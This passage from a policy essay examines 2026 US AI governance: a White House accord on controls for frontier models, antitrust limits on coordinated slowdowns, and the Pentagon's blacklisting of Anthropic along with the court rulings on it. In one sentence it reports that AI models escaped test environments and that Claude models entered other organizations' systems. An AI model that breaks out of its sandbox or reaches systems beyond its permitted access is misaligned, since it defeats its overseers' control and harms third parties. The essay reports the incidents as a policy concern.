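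His complaint is stronger while the body remains private. Three labs can copy FINRA's committees and tests without the government's help, but only Congress can make membership compulsory and put the body under federal supervision, as with FINRA. Until Congress does, a smaller company that thinks the tests favor the founding labs has no regulator to appeal to.

### The White House accord

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives who signed: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

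The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models. Much of this was familiar to the three labs.

| Layer | What a company should do | What the labs already had |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Safety frameworks and tests for dangerous abilities |
| Internal checking | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | California's SB 53 already required large developers to describe how they make sure they follow their own frameworks |
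| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Testing agreements with CAISI, a promise of outside evaluators under Europe's code of practice, and Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators |
| Board oversight | Have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in 2024 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could sign the accord without changing much, which is some of the best evidence that the government has been ratifying the labs' choices. The accord doesn't match those choices exactly, since an audit of all a lab's controls is broader than a test of one model, and the accord may have asked more of Meta or xAI than of the other signers.

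The exception is the promise to keep models from hacking, whose terms the labs had plainly not met. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got beyond a test environment, including four in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems. A penalty might have made a difference here, but the accord has none, and nobody to enforce it. A company that skips its audit breaks no new rule. Trump told reporters that the commitments were "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves.

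Although the accord is only a signed promise, lawyers for somebody injured by a model could cite its four layers as what the industry itself considered reasonable care. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Congress had no binding rule ready to replace the accord, because senators had still not published their bill to let the government block unsafe models.

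According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had its board committee then, so a company can have the fourth layer and still ignore a warning. This is the usual argument for an outside body that can give orders.

### Why a joint slowdown needs the state

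US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between two labs to hold back their next models could violate it, because customers would wait longer for a better product. Good intentions are not a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

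Customers can sue for three times what they lost. Suppose four labs agree to a 60-day delay, and a court values the loss at $5 for each of 20 million subscribers. The total loss would be $100 million and the award would be $300 million, and any one lab could have to pay all of it. A cautious company lawyer would advise against joining the agreement.

The law leaves labs free to do several things that look similar:

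- A lab can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run.
- Several labs can make the same choice independently, as long as they have not agreed to.
- Competitors can jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. This protects a petition like "Pacing the Frontier".

Sharing safety research is neither automatically legal nor automatically illegal under antitrust law. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition. An agreement between labs to pool methods for catching would-be bomb makers would therefore probably survive a legal challenge, while an agreement to limit how capable their models can be would be much riskier.

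On September 18, six days after Amodei called for pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because executives can voice the same opinion without agreeing to act on it, and much of what they wanted was government action. It would look stronger if the plaintiffs found that the labs had privately agreed to a common limit.

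Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, about different kinds of work. Labs can exchange test methods or warn each other of an attack at little legal risk, and OpenAI would have no good excuse for putting that off. Amodei's second step depends on competitors promising to delay their best products, which carries more legal risk.

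Gomez's cartel would be much easier to run under a waiver, so Congress would need to limit the waiver to named safety topics, have officials attend the meetings and let smaller companies join them. In November, most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The labs would learn from guidance when the government might sue them, but their customers could still sue.

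The Defense Production Act of 1950 might help AI companies agree to slow down. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense, and companies that follow one get a legal defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. To use it for AI, officials would have to argue that slower progress served national defense, which the current administration seems unlikely to do.

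The simplest solution is a law that orders every lab to wait. Labs that obeyed it would not be making an agreement with each other, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear.

### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic began over how the military could use Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

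Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

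Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told defense contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even work that had nothing to do with the military. The designation is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage American systems, and in March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) observed that the government had never before applied it to a domestic company.

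**The government's case** is that an army can't rely on a supplier that may object in the middle of an operation. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses of Claude and its ability to alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

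Thayer (2026) gave the view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but thinks a vendor creates real uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. There is also a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but can't remove Amodei.

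In defending Anthropic's two restrictions, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude or enforce the terms by technical means.

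Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential. They could both make sense if the company were untrustworthy but irreplaceable, but Hegseth said at the same meeting that he had many other vendors to choose from.

### Two rulings

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin decided one in California on August 27. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided the other 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's opinion at length.

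| Issue | California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition of a risk? | No | Yes, and its motives don't matter |
| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the military has deployed it | Yes, through the training of each new version |
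| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The judges disagree less about the technology than it seems, because they considered different versions of Claude. Lin considered the copy already on military systems, which Anthropic can't reach. The D.C. Circuit considered the next version, since the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both descriptions are accurate, and an AI supplier has more continuing influence over its product than a rifle maker does.

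But every lab trains its own models, so the same reasoning would apply to OpenAI or Google if either refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, and not as covering a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product.

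She seems to me to have the better reading...

 or at least the safer one, because the government has an easy remedy for an honest refusal, which is to buy from somebody else. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do that.

The September ruling left the designation in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's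 Case Next?*, 2026).

The government remained interested in Anthropic's models after the blacklist. Lin found that the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract right after the designation, and that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in August.

### Could officials misuse a power to slow AI?

Anthropic is suing the government for abusing one power while asking Congress to give the government a greater one. These positions are consistent, since one can want a state that is strong but bound by rules. But the Pentagon dispute shows how officials might use a safety power for other purposes.

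Amodei's November plan would let an agency extend the waiting period for a new model. If Alder, the invented lab, refused to let the military use its new model for surveillance, officials could keep extending the wait, citing safety, until Alder changed its mind. Alder would struggle to prove that the safety concern was a pretext, because nobody can measure the risks precisely. Anthropic could show retaliation in California largely because Trump and Hegseth had attacked it in public, and more discreet officials would leave less evidence.

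Courts may also be too slow to help. The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite Anthropic's case, but the judgment still came 200 days after the petition. In the earlier example of a lab that speeds up with each generation, the next three models together took 195 days. A lab that won such a case in the end stage could be three generations behind its rivals by then.

A judge might also decline to suspend the order in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military technology during an active conflict. A government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence could make the same argument about almost any order to a lab.

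This helps explain why Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make the government go to court first, even though a dangerous model would stay available during the case. Congress could shorten that wait with a court that is cleared to see classified evidence and has to rule within, say, two weeks.

### Could the state take over a lab?

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the closest the government is known to have come to taking control of a frontier lab in 2026. The act lets the president make a company put defense orders ahead of its other business. It is much less clear that it lets him demand a product the company doesn't offer, such as Claude without its restrictions. Seizing a lab outright would be harder still to justify legally. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized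 the seizure.

A takeover could also happen gradually and without an announcement. The government might first require priority access to a lab's best model, then remove the limits on its use, keep it from other customers, and finally choose what the lab trains next. The company would keep its shareholders and chief executive, but officials would make the important decisions. Parts of this already have some basis in policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 5 told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The June directive showed that the government could take a model away from everyone else.

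State control would have advantages in the end stage. A single national project would end the commercial race between American labs and the antitrust problem. The government could also guard model weights with the security it uses for nuclear secrets. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that major governments might set up a joint project.

Whether state ownership would make anyone safer depends on what the government wanted. In its June order the administration promised to have the best technology "deployed rapidly", and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude. The state would also be inspecting its own project. Axios reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the July statement, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

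The labs would keep some leverage, because officials can requisition computers more easily than they can replace the few thousand people who know how to use them. Staff at OpenAI and Google have already sided against the government by filing a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, although their employers compete with it. The labs' leverage will shrink as models take over more of the research.

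Labs that want a strong state could ask for limits on its power in the same bill. Congress could bar a safety agency from considering what a lab sells to the military, or on what terms, when the agency decides whether to approve or delay a model. Congress would have to amend the Defense Production Act separately, because a president could otherwise bypass the agency and use that law instead.
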